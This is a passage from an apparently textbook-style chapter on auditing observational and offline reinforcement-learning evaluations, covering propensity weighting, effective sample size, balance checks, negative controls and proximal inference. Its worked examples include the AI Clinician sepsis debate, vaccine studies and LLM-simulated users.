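The log of 1,000 patients without a severity column could come from an almost perfect protocol, in which all patients are eligible on admission, clinicians decide at that moment whether to treat them, and follow-up starts immediately and misses nobody. The estimates still wrongly rank "never treat" above "always treat". The protocol prevents errors in how analysts arrange the data, but it doesn't let them adjust for an unrecorded reason for treatment, such as severity.

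The RCT-DUPLICATE team reported estimates from each carefully designed group of patients before and after adjustment for recorded variables, so the two steps can be examined separately. In the four examples below, a hazard ratio under 1 favours the first-named drug.

| Trial | Emulation before adjustment | Emulation after adjustment | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes drug, heart disease and stroke) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
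| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes drug, heart disease and stroke) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis drug, fractures) | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| CAROLINA (one diabetes drug against another, heart disease and stroke) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

With design alone, before adjustment, the drug in LEADER looked far too good. The osteoporosis drug in HORIZON-PFT looked slightly harmful, as one would expect if doctors gave it to patients at higher risk of fracture. Adjustment moved both estimates most of the way to the corresponding trial results. In CAROLINA, which compared two active drugs for the same condition, adjustment had little confounding to remove.

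In the emulation of the SAVOR-TIMI trial, a gap remained after adjustment. The trial compared its drug with a placebo, but the emulation replaced the placebo with a much cheaper class of older drugs. Wang and Schneeweiss expected the two groups to differ in income and social circumstances, which insurance claims capture poorly. The team had balanced the groups on recorded characteristics, but Noma points out that groups balanced this way may still differ in other characteristics.

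## Checking overlap and balance in the sepsis studies

Analysts should check whether the log supports a fair comparison on the recorded confounders before they look for unrecorded ones, because an estimate that fails this check is already unreliable. The AI Clinician, a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis, is the best-known case for learning these checks. Its developers estimated that it would outperform doctors, but a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the doctors under the same method.

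### The AI Clinician and its claim

Sepsis can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels, but they disagree about the best doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn better doses from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The records, from the public MIMIC-III database, cover up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis for each patient, in four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as vital signs, laboratory results and doses.

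The team used 80% of the admissions to build the system. A clustering algorithm sorted every four-hour record into one of 750 patient states, grouping records with similar readings. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, including zero, which gives 25 possible actions. The team counted how often each action in each state led to each other state, and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step. An algorithm called policy iteration then used the counts to find the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

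To estimate the policy's value, the team used weighted importance sampling. This divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The result always lies within the range of the observed outcomes, even when very few patients carry the weight. A patient's weight drops to zero if their treatment departs even once from a fixed recommendation, so the team softened the policy for the evaluation to take the recommended action 99% of the time and the other actions a combined 1%.

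They built 500 versions of the system and chose the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on the remaining 20% of admissions. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, where the outcome was survival to hospital discharge. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

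Without discounting, a mortality of $m$ gives a value of $100 - 200m$, so a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%. In the test data, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. Discounting lowers the implied mortality further, to below 2% for a stay of 14 steps, which is about the average in the Boston data. Komorowski and colleagues themselves write that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had uniformly failed for 10 to 15 years.

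### Why giving no drugs looked better than the doctors

The developers had also estimated the value of giving no drugs to anyone. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that this policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same problem in 2018 in a similar analysis of 19,275 MIMIC-III patients. With one of their weighted estimators, never treating patients seemed to outperform every other policy. The estimate for that policy gave weight only to patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and those patients were at lower risk to begin with.

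The developers accepted this explanation in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), but denied that the problem affected the AI policy. The policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do, and the developers argued that it would mostly have recommended no drugs if the evaluation strongly favoured healthy, untreated patients.

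This defence has two weaknesses. The first is that importance weighting is supposed to correct for differences in severity. In the log of 1,000 patients from the first section, each untreated severe patient has a weight of 5 to represent the severe patients who were treated, which gives "never treat" its true value of 0.70. The correction fails if hardly any severe patients went untreated, or if the 750 states mix severe and mild cases. Either problem could also distort the estimate for the AI policy, by an unknown amount. The second weakness is that the AI's doses are poor evidence about the evaluation, because they came from the transition counts, and weighted importance sampling was used only to choose among 500 finished versions of the policy.

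Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They presented a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while their version advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one chosen example proves little. The objection is fair, but Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, saw a similar tendency in their own learned policies. Most of the sickest patients received aggressive treatment, and many died. Because there were almost no records of such patients going untreated, the algorithm could rate a rarely tried action above treatments with known poor results.

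Auditors can look for such recommendations systematically. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes changing a patient's readings in controlled ways and checking the policy's response against clinical guidelines. This can expose a dangerous rule without an estimate of the policy's value.

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI's has a simpler explanation. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own learned policy and found the same U shape, with mortality lowest when the gap was near zero. They found a U shape again when they replaced the policy's recommendations with random doses, and also with no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses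 given, so a large gap usually meant that the patient had received a large dose.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that their system was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to direct treatment, and that it needed prospective testing. That limits the system's intended use, but a proof of concept still depends on whether the estimated advantage is real.

### Listing the reasons and estimating propensities

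To audit the recorded confounders for a sepsis policy, the auditor starts by asking the doctors and nurses who chose the actions what would make them give more fluid, less or none, and then looks for each answer in the log. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, give a patient's heart condition and the events of the previous 24 hours as examples of the information a good dosing decision requires.

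The auditor also checks that the patient states still capture each reason for treatment after the raw data are converted. A state that holds only current readings, for example, is the same whether a blood pressure of 65 is falling or rising. Small choices in this step can change the policy greatly. When Gottesman and colleagues reran a clustering into 100 states with different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

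Doctors sometimes choose an action because they have stopped trying to prolong a patient's life. Komorowski and colleagues excluded such patients because the system could learn harmful rules from their treatment. They inferred that treatment had been withdrawn when a patient had received vasopressors, was no longer receiving them when the data ended, and died within 24 hours. This rule makes eligibility depend on the outcome. If two patients stop receiving vasopressors at the same time and only one dies within 24 hours, the rule excludes only that patient. Identifying these patients from notes written when doctors decided to withdraw treatment would avoid the problem.

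The next step is to estimate the propensity of each action from the recorded reasons. An analyst can count actions within each state, or fit a model if the state consists of continuous readings. The analyst should test the model on patients it was not trained on. For example, among decisions where the model gives an action a 20% probability, clinicians should have chosen that action about 20% of the time.

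Errors in small propensities matter most, because the propensity is the denominator of the weight. If the true value is 0.04 and the model estimates 0.01, the weight is four times too large. In their position paper *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that their sepsis propensity model tended to make its largest errors where its probabilities were small. A standard recalibration method pushed more probabilities towards 0 and 1 and made the largest weights larger.

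### Weights and effective sample size

The auditor can use the propensities to calculate each patient's weight and examine the patients with the largest weights. The average weight across the whole log should be close to 1. For "always treat" in the log of 1,000 patients, the weights of the treated severe cases add up to 400 × 1.25 = 500, and those of the treated mild cases to 100 × 5 = 500. Untreated patients have a weight of 0, so the average is exactly 1. An average far below 1 suggests that the propensities are wrong or that the log lacks histories the policy would produce. Weighted importance sampling can hide this problem because it divides by the sum of the weights, which gives a plausible estimate even when the average weight is too low.

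The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision as the weighted log:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For "always treat", the sum of the weights is 1,000 and the sum of their squares is 400 × 1.25² + 100 × 5² = 3,125. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 3,125 = 320, although 500 patients received treatment. If nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 1,024, the effective sample size is 1.02, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient's outcome.

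Gottesman and colleagues (2018) used a simpler measure, the number of patients with a non-zero weight under the learned policy. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test data had one. The effective sample size can be no higher than that count, and unequal weights would make it lower. Even with equal weights and the cohort's mortality of 21%, a sample of 25 gives a 95% interval of about 16 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a policy that halves mortality from one that has no effect.

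The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 in the whole cohort. Short stays are more likely to match the policy because they give doctors fewer chances to depart from it. In principle, the few long stays that match should get weights large enough to represent the others, but if none match, the weighted data include no long stays. A policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state did not do much better, leaving 167 patients with an average stay of six steps.

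Komorowski and colleagues defended the overlap in their data by showing that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This checks single decisions, but the weights depend on whole sequences of decisions. Even if doctors had chosen the recommended action half the time at every step, only one in 16,384 stays of 14 steps would match the recommendations throughout.

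Softening the policy does not help much either. If the policy gives its recommended action a probability of 99% and divides the remaining 1% equally, each of the 24 other actions has a probability of about 0.0004. Each time the doctors choose one of those actions, the numerator of the patient's weight is multiplied by about 1/2,400. The weight is no longer zero, but it usually has little effect on the estimate.

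A better remedy is to evaluate a policy that the log can support. Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies close to current practice, and policies that give substantial probability to several reasonable doses. Any claim must then be about the policy that was evaluated. If a hospital evaluates a policy that chooses among several doses but installs software that always recommends only one, the evaluation does not apply to the installed software.

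### Comparing patients before and after weighting

Effective sample size measures how much data remains, but it can't tell the auditor whether the weights have made the groups comparable. For that, the auditor compares each recorded characteristic between the groups, before and after weighting. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference:

$$d = \frac{|\bar x_1 - \bar x_0|}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}$$

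Here $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_0$ are the averages of a characteristic in the treated and untreated groups, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the corresponding standard deviations before weighting. Common thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 are conventions, and a small imbalance in a strong predictor of death can matter more than a large one in a weak predictor.

In the log of 1,000 patients, 80% of the treated and 20% of the untreated are severe cases. The standard deviation is 0.4 in both groups, so the standardized difference is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The table shows the effect of two sets of weights.

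| Weights | Severe among treated | Severe among untreated | Standardised difference | Value of "always treat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Propensities that use severity | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.775 |
| Propensities that ignore severity | 80% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.67 |

A balance check is good at catching errors like the one in the last row. The log records severity, but the analyst left it out of the propensity model, so the imbalance remains.

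### Balance checks on the sepsis data

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied such checks to the sepsis problem in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*. They used the same database, four-hour steps and 25 actions as the AI Clinician, with up to 18 steps per patient. The earlier studies they followed, which used continuous patient readings instead of 750 states, had not fitted propensity models, so the team trained its own with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. At each step, they compared the average readings of patients who had received different sequences of treatment, with and without weights.

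They judged balance by whether the standardised difference stayed below 0.25 at every step and whether weighting reduced the differences.

The data failed the 0.25 test. On the second criterion, weighting improved balance only in the first three steps in the training data and the first two steps (eight hours of a three-day record) in the test data. With fluid doses alone, which meant five actions instead of 25, the improvement lasted for the first four steps in the test data. Shortening the records before training sometimes made the improvement last one step longer and never made balance worse.

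Spear and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that the propensity models are wrong or the studies are confounded, in which case the published policy values are probably biased. The second is that the weights vary so much over long sequences that existing balance measures are unreliable. They conclude that, in either case, nobody can call the existing studies statistically robust.

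There is good evidence for the second reading. With 25 actions, there are 625 possible treatment sequences after two steps and 15,625 after three, so most sequences have very few patients. With five actions, the number reaches 625 only after four steps. In the test data, balance stopped improving at the same number of sequences in both analyses, as we would expect if the main problem was too few patients. But the fluid-only propensity model was also more accurate, so sample size may not be the whole explanation.

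The failed 0.25 test is weaker evidence of imbalance than it seems. Spear and colleagues divide the difference in averages by its standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows, instead of by the standard deviation. They acknowledge that this makes the values larger and that the usual threshold may not apply. Even if a coin toss had assigned treatment in a large sample, this measure would exceed 0.25 by chance about 80% of the time.

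Comparing readings at later steps can also mislead, because the derivation behind the measure assumes that correct weights would give every treatment sequence the same average readings. That holds at the first step, but later readings depend on earlier treatment. Suppose a coin toss decides who receives fluid, and the fluid raises blood pressure from 60 to 70. At the next step the two groups differ by 10 points, even though there is no confounding and the propensities are correct. Some of the late imbalance may therefore be an effect of treatment. A sound check compares patients whose treatment was the same up to that step and differs only in the current action, or uses characteristics measured before the first decision.

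Spear and colleagues also show that common ways of stabilising weights can make a balance check misleading. One is clipping, which caps the largest weights. Over a long sequence nearly every weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally and the weighted comparison becomes the unweighted one. Dividing by the sum of the weights has a similar effect when few patients share a sequence. In both cases balance seemed to improve for the whole record because the weighting no longer had any effect. An auditor should therefore check balance before and after clipping, and report how many patients the cap affected.

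### Why balance cannot reveal an unrecorded confounder

Spear and colleagues also describe their check as a test for hidden confounding. They suggest that if the propensity model can fit any pattern, any remaining imbalance would measure only hidden confounding. They did not investigate this claim, and a short calculation shows it is wrong for variables missing from the log.

Let $x$ be the recorded variables, $u$ an unrecorded confounder and $e(x)$ the probability of treatment given $x$ alone. For any function $g(x)$ of the recorded variables, such as age or blood pressure, the weighted average among the treated is

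$$E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{a=1\}\,g(x)}{e(x)}\right] = E\!\left[\frac{g(x)\,P(a=1 \mid x)}{e(x)}\right] = E[g(x)]$$

The same argument gives $E[g(x)]$ for the untreated, so the recorded variables balance perfectly. The calculation doesn't involve the confounder $u$, so this holds however strong $u$ is. A perfectly flexible propensity model therefore passes the balance check whether or not there is hidden confounding.

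The paper's conclusion differs because its balance check covers all the confounders, including the one left out of the propensity model. An analyst can run this check only if the log contains the omitted confounder.

Suppose the log in the example of 1,000 patients has a column for sex but none for severity, and half the patients in every group are women. The propensity of treatment is 0.5 for both sexes, so each treated patient has a weight of 2. Sex balances perfectly, the average weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 500. Balance and the average weight are as good as when the log recorded severity, and the effective sample size is larger than the 320 obtained then. Yet the estimated value of "always treat" is 0.67 instead of 0.775.

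An unrecorded reason for treatment can sometimes affect a recorded variable. For example, nurses may measure blood pressure more often when a patient looks unwell. If the propensity model omits the number of measurements, the auditor may notice that this number differs between the groups. Adding it to the model will restore the balance, but will remove the confounding only to the extent that the number of measurements captures how the patient looked.

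### Results that change with the evaluation method

Even if a study passes these checks, its results can depend on the choice of estimator and reward. Luo and colleagues tested this in the sepsis data by comparing ten policies across nine measures, three rewards, 13 patient groups and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Some of the policies were learned and others were naive, such as giving random doses or giving everyone the maximum dose. The best policy changed with the reward and the measure, and naive policies sometimes beat both the learned policies and the doctors.

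One comparison used a reward based on an early-warning score for deterioration, where values closer to zero are better. The doctors' result was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling gave −4.62 for always using the maximum dose, slightly worse than the doctors, and −3.84 for random doses. A doubly robust estimator gave −0.19 for the maximum dose, and its estimates for all ten policies were far better than the doctors' result. Such an estimator needs either a good outcome model or good propensities, and Luo and colleagues found large errors in both.

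They recommend including naive policies, such as random dosing, in every evaluation, a useful test that takes little effort. If random doses appear to save more patients than doctors do, the auditor has good reason to distrust the method's estimate for the learned policy too. Passing the test proves less, because an estimator can rank a naive policy correctly and still be wrong about a plausible one.

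Random variation in training can also look like a difference between policies. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) tested ways of adding structured medical knowledge to a sepsis policy, using 16,912 stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. It estimated policy values with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). In a single training run, some methods appeared to help and others to harm, but over five runs the differences were smaller than the variation between random seeds. FQE does not use importance weights, so it produces no effective sample size that would reveal poor overlap. Where the log has few examples of a recommended action, the regression extrapolates from other cases. An auditor should therefore estimate propensities for the recommended actions even when the evaluation method does not require them.

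Weighted importance sampling is also still used. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used it to compare an AI policy with clinicians on 6,928 MIMIC-IV patients, and calculated a confidence interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws patients from the log to measure how much the estimate varies. However many samples are drawn, the interval does not account for error caused by treatment histories that do not appear in the log or by unrecorded reasons for treatment.

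## Using negative controls to detect unrecorded confounding

A balance check covers only the variables in the log. An auditor who suspects an unrecorded confounder can use a negative control, which is a comparison where the true effect is known to be zero. A negative control outcome is an outcome the action cannot affect, such as something that happened before it. A negative control action is an action that cannot affect the outcome. The auditor repeats the evaluation with the control in place of the real outcome or action, and an estimate clearly different from zero reveals a bias.

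Laboratory scientists do something similar when they leave the key ingredient out of an experiment. Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010, according to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) in *Negative controls and how to use them*. Their definition first requires that a control outcome have no causal link with the action, and that a control action have none with the outcome. Second, the control must share the unrecorded causes that could confound the real comparison. An auditor can often settle the first condition from timing or medical knowledge. The second concerns causes that nobody recorded, so the auditor has to argue for it from knowledge of how people made the decisions.

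### Influenza vaccination and deaths before the flu season

Many studies of older people found that influenza vaccination halved the risk of dying in winter. *Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people* explains why this was implausible. Influenza causes about 5% of winter deaths, so the claimed benefit was about ten times the number of deaths the vaccine could prevent. Influenza deaths had also not fallen measurably since 1980, although vaccination coverage had risen from 15% to 65%.

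*Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested for confounding by looking at months when little influenza was circulating. The study followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years. The table compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people.

| Period | Relative risk of death (95% interval) | Relative risk of hospital admission for pneumonia (95% interval) |
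|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.72 (0.59 to 0.89) |
| During the flu season | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.89) |
| After the flu season | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) | 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07) |

Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die before the season began, when the vaccine had almost nothing to prevent. Evidently, healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. This bias was large enough to explain the whole apparent benefit during the season. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses did not help and moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods.

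The bias seems to fade over the year, perhaps because many of the frailest unvaccinated people die early on. Dividing the winter estimate by the pre-season estimate assumes that the bias stays constant, so it probably overcorrects. It gives 0.56/0.39 = 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. The midpoint between 0.39 and 0.74 on a ratio scale is 0.54, close to the 0.56 seen during the season. This rough calculation shows no sign of a large benefit, but it could not detect a real reduction of a few per cent.

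*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a similar control in a study of COVID-19 vaccination among US veterans. The control outcome was infection within ten days of vaccination, before the vaccine could have had an effect. Such a short window can introduce its own bias because people with symptoms may postpone their appointment. This would lower infections among the newly vaccinated for a few days without affecting the comparison months later.

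### An earlier adverse event in the log of 1,000 patients

The log of 1,000 patients has no column for severity, but suppose it records whether each patient fainted before the treatment decision. Fainting occurred in 60% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Given what clinicians knew about severity, it had no further effect on their decisions.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases with the event | 240 of 400 | 60 of 100 |
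| Mild cases with the event | 10 of 100 | 40 of 400 |
| All patients with the event | 250 of 500 (50%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

The auditor sees only the last row. Treatment cannot have caused an event that preceded it, so the gap of 30 percentage points shows that the groups already differed before treatment. If the log contained severity, correct weighting would close the gap. The treated events would count as 240 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 350 and the untreated ones as 60 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 350, which is 35% of 1,000 in each group.

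We can't infer the size of the bias in survival from the size of the gap. If the event occurred in 30% of severe cases instead of 60%, the gap would shrink to 12 points, but the bias in the survival estimates would not change.

An auditor must also keep the control out of the adjustment. Suppose an analyst notices the imbalance and adds the earlier event to the propensity model. The event rate becomes 35% in both groups, the same as after correct weighting, but the estimated value of "always treat" rises only from 0.67 to 0.69 (the true value is 0.775), and that of "never treat" falls only from 0.82 to 0.79 (the true value is 0.70). The ranking is still wrong, and the auditor can no longer use the control to detect the error, because adjustment balances any variable it includes. Adjusting for such an event may be sensible, but the auditor then needs another control for the test.

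### Simulated users who change with the intervention

Companies increasingly test AI systems on simulated users. They give a large language model (LLM) a short description of a person, let it talk to two versions of an agent, and compare its ratings. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is closer to an observational study than a randomised trial, even though both arms use the same description, and uses negative controls to show it.

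Their argument concerns the traits that the description omits. Let $\ell$ be the traits in the prompt, such as age and sex, and $u$ everything else about the person. In a randomised trial, the average outcome under intervention $a$ is

$$E[Y^a \mid \ell] = \sum_u E[Y \mid a,u,\ell]\,P(u \mid \ell)$$

The mix of people, $P(u \mid \ell)$, is the same in both arms. An LLM has learned from records in which people chose what to do, so the intervention itself carries information about the person. The simulation therefore produces

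$$E[Y \mid a,\ell] = \sum_u E[Y \mid a,u,\ell]\,P(u \mid a,\ell)$$

and the mix of people now depends on $a$. For example, a man whose health coach discusses training in technical terms may become a serious athlete in the simulation, while the same man with a less technical coach becomes someone who rarely exercises. Lin and colleagues call this user drift. A model that had learned from the log of 1,000 patients would likewise picture a severe case 80% of the time when told that a patient was treated, and 20% of the time when told otherwise.

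The observed effect is the true effect plus a selection bias. This bias is the change in the average outcome when one arm's population is swapped for the other's under the same intervention, averaged over the two interventions. For the 1,000 patients, the change is −21 points with treatment and −24 points without it, so the bias is −22.5 points and a true gain of 7.5 points appears as a loss of 15.

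Nobody can observe $u$ in full, so Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about traits that the intervention should not change, such as race. They measure drift with the total variation distance between the answers $z$ in the two arms:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \bigl|P(z \mid a=1,\ell) - P(z \mid a=0,\ell)\bigr|$$

It is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions do not overlap. For the earlier adverse event, with rates of 50% and 20%, it is 0.30.

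The team tested six models: GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Qwen3-30B. Each simulated person began with only an age and a sex, which the team took from real participants in three datasets.

| Setting | Intervention | Main outcome | Negative controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | A statement for or against making border security a priority | Priority given to reducing illegal immigration | Citizenship, race, party, ideology and five other policy priorities |
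| Book and film recommendations | An agent that discusses the title favourably or unfavourably | Likelihood of reading or watching it | Citizenship, race, party, ideology and having heard of the title before |

For most models, the team simulated 100 people, with 30 trials per person in each arm. For Gemini 3 Flash, it simulated 10 people with five trials each. The team asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so an answer about race could not influence the main outcome.

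Before any adjustment, the controls differed substantially between arms across models and datasets. In the survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, but the small Gemma-3-4B drifted much more. With films, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they infer more from context. This explanation fits the film results but not Gemma-3-4B's large drift in the survey.

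Chance also contributes to the distance, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. If yes and no are equally likely answers, the average distance without any drift is about 0.10 with 30 trials per arm and about 0.25 with five. Averaging over more people does not remove this contribution. Running the same arm twice would show how large it is for each question.

To reduce drift, the team asked the simulated users about more traits in both arms, picked one of the answers at random for each person, and added it to that person's description in both arms. They then restarted the conversations. The first three rounds added region, income, education, marital status, religion and religious attendance. Ten more rounds added answers to 20 questions related to the experiment, such as whether the person's industry often employs immigrants.

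In the survey, drift fell over the full adjustment, although for several models it first rose as general demographic traits were added. It began to fall once the adjustment included religion and kept falling with the targeted questions. With books and films, drift fell for many models, including Gemma-4-31B in both settings, but stayed roughly flat for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects of the interventions changed during the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them.

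This is good evidence that drift occurs, but weaker evidence that the adjustment gives correct effect estimates, because the study has no human trial to compare them with. Some added traits, such as a person's preferred news network, also nearly determine the control answers about party and ideology. Those answers may stabilise while other traits continue to drift, much as the fainting episodes balanced once the analyst had adjusted for them. A few of the controls are also questionable. For example, a statement about national security could change how highly a real person ranks terrorism as a priority, so a difference in that answer does not necessarily mean that the simulated person has changed.

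George Gui and Olivier Toubia had earlier found signs of the same confounding in simulated economic experiments. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) proposes telling the model which variable the experiment randomises and which values that variable could have taken. This should make the model less likely to infer things about the simulated person from the chosen value. Gui and Toubia tested such prompts on a series of models up to GPT-4.1.

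### Controls for logs of AI agents

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) applied a related check to whole code repositories. It compared 74 Java repositories that adopted coding agents with 77 similar ones that did not. Agents cannot affect code written before they arrive, so the study set the adoption date three months too early and tested for an effect. It found no significant effect (p = 0.427). A separate test found no significant divergence in the two groups' trends in the months before adoption (p = 0.896).

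A high p-value is only limited reassurance here. The main analysis estimated that adoption reduced the density of structural flaws by 6.7%, because the code grew while the number of flaws stayed about the same. If the placebo estimate was about as precise as the main one, the test could easily have missed a spurious effect of 4%. Larsen and Moghaddam also note that adoption may be part of a wider modernisation of a project. If the other changes happened in the same month as adoption, earlier months would show no sign of them. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) similarly checks earlier trends, after matching repositories on six months of activity and on their longer history.

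These checks concern a team's decision to adopt an agent, but an audit of tickets has to address the decision about which tasks to call the agent for. The controls in the next table are proposed for this second decision and have not been tested.

| Proposed control | Why its true effect is zero | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The repository's rate of failed tests in the month before the agent was called | The failures came before the call | Staff may choose the hard tickets within each repository, which this rate does not measure |
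| The number of times the same ticket was reopened before the call | The agent had not yet worked on it | Most tickets may be new, leaving too few cases |
| A user's error rate in the tasks before switching to another model | The new model had not yet done anything | One unlucky run may prompt the switch, without the later tasks being harder |
| A call to the agent that never ran because the service was down | No agent worked on the ticket | The delay may itself lower the chance of success |

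The failed call is a negative control action. Suppose staff resolve 70% of the tickets for which nobody called the agent, but only 50% of those for which they called it during an outage and then did the work themselves. The agent cannot have caused this 20-point difference. If the failed call caused only a short delay, the most likely explanation is that people call the agent for harder tickets. In that case, the agent's raw success rate will understate how well it would do on all tickets.

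A repository's failure rate is easier to obtain but a weaker test. The rate could be the same for tickets with and without the agent even if staff in every repository send the agent their worst problems. An auditor who wants to use the rate should first ask staff whether they choose when to use the agent by repository or by ticket.

### Why a passed test can mislead

A negative control that is unrelated to the hidden confounder will not reveal the bias, however large it is. If fainting were equally common in severe and mild cases, it would be equally common among treated and untreated patients, even though the estimated value of "never treat" would still be 12 points too high.

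Two biases can also cancel. Suppose staff are so busy with treated patients that they record only 40% of those patients' earlier events. The recorded rate among the treated then falls from 50% to 20%, the same as among the untreated. Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn in *Negative controls* that such errors can hide confounding, and that a failed test does not necessarily mean the real comparison is confounded. Faulty measurement or missing data can produce a difference in the control alone.

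Sometimes there are too few events to detect confounding. If fainting occurred in 0.6% of severe cases and 0.1% of mild ones, we would expect two or three events among the 500 treated patients and one among the untreated. The underlying risks would differ by a factor of 2.5, but no test could distinguish that from chance.

Bots and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state in advance what they will count as a null result and which direction they expect the bias to take. An auditor could, for instance, count a result as null only if the whole confidence interval for the control lies within 3 points of zero, instead of accepting any difference that is not statistically significant. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, of which 43.5% did not specify which type of bias they were testing for and only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the real comparison.

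Many negative controls can help if their results agree, but conflicting results are hard to interpret, and averaging them may hide biases that run in opposite directions. Another approach uses the spread of many control estimates to widen confidence intervals and adjust p-values. The first study to do this used 37 control drugs for one question and 67 for another. This approach does not require each control to share the confounders of the real comparison, but the controls as a set must represent the biases that affect that comparison. The adjustment also makes real effects easier to miss.

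### Correcting the bias with two proxies

A single negative control can reveal confounding without showing how much it changes the policy value, because the auditor does not know how closely the control tracks the unrecorded confounder. A second control can supply that information. This method, called proximal causal inference, treats the controls as proxies, meaning indirect and noisy measurements of the confounder. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) traces the method's theoretical foundation to a 2018 paper by Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen.

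Suppose the log of 1,000 patients also records whether staff telephoned the family before the treatment decision. They called for 70% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The call has no effect on survival, so it is a negative control action. The earlier fainting remains the control outcome.

| Action | Family called | Patients | Fainted earlier | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Yes | 300 | 170 (56.7%) | 187 (62.3%) |
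| Treated | No | 200 | 80 (40.0%) | 148 (74.0%) |
| Untreated | Yes | 150 | 50 (33.3%) | 107 (71.3%) |
| Untreated | No | 350 | 50 (14.3%) | 303 (86.6%) |

Among treated patients, those whose families got a call had a fainting rate 16.7 points higher and a survival rate 11.7 points lower, so survival falls by 0.7 points for each extra point of fainting. Treated patients without a call had a fainting rate of 40%, compared with 35% across all 1,000 patients. Adjusting for this 5-point difference raises their survival rate by 3.5 points and gives an estimate of 77.5% for "always treat", which is the true value. For untreated patients, survival falls by 0.8 points for each extra point of fainting, and the same steps give an estimate of 70%, which is also correct. Both estimates are calculated without using severity.

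The method works because fainting and survival both depend on the share of severe cases in a group. As that share changes, the two rates move along a straight line. The telephone call supplies two points on the line, so the auditor can read off survival at the fainting rate of the whole population.

The general version replaces the line with a bridge function $h_a(w)$ of the control outcome $w$, chosen so that for every value of the confounder

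$$E[h_a(w) \mid u] = E[Y^a \mid u]$$

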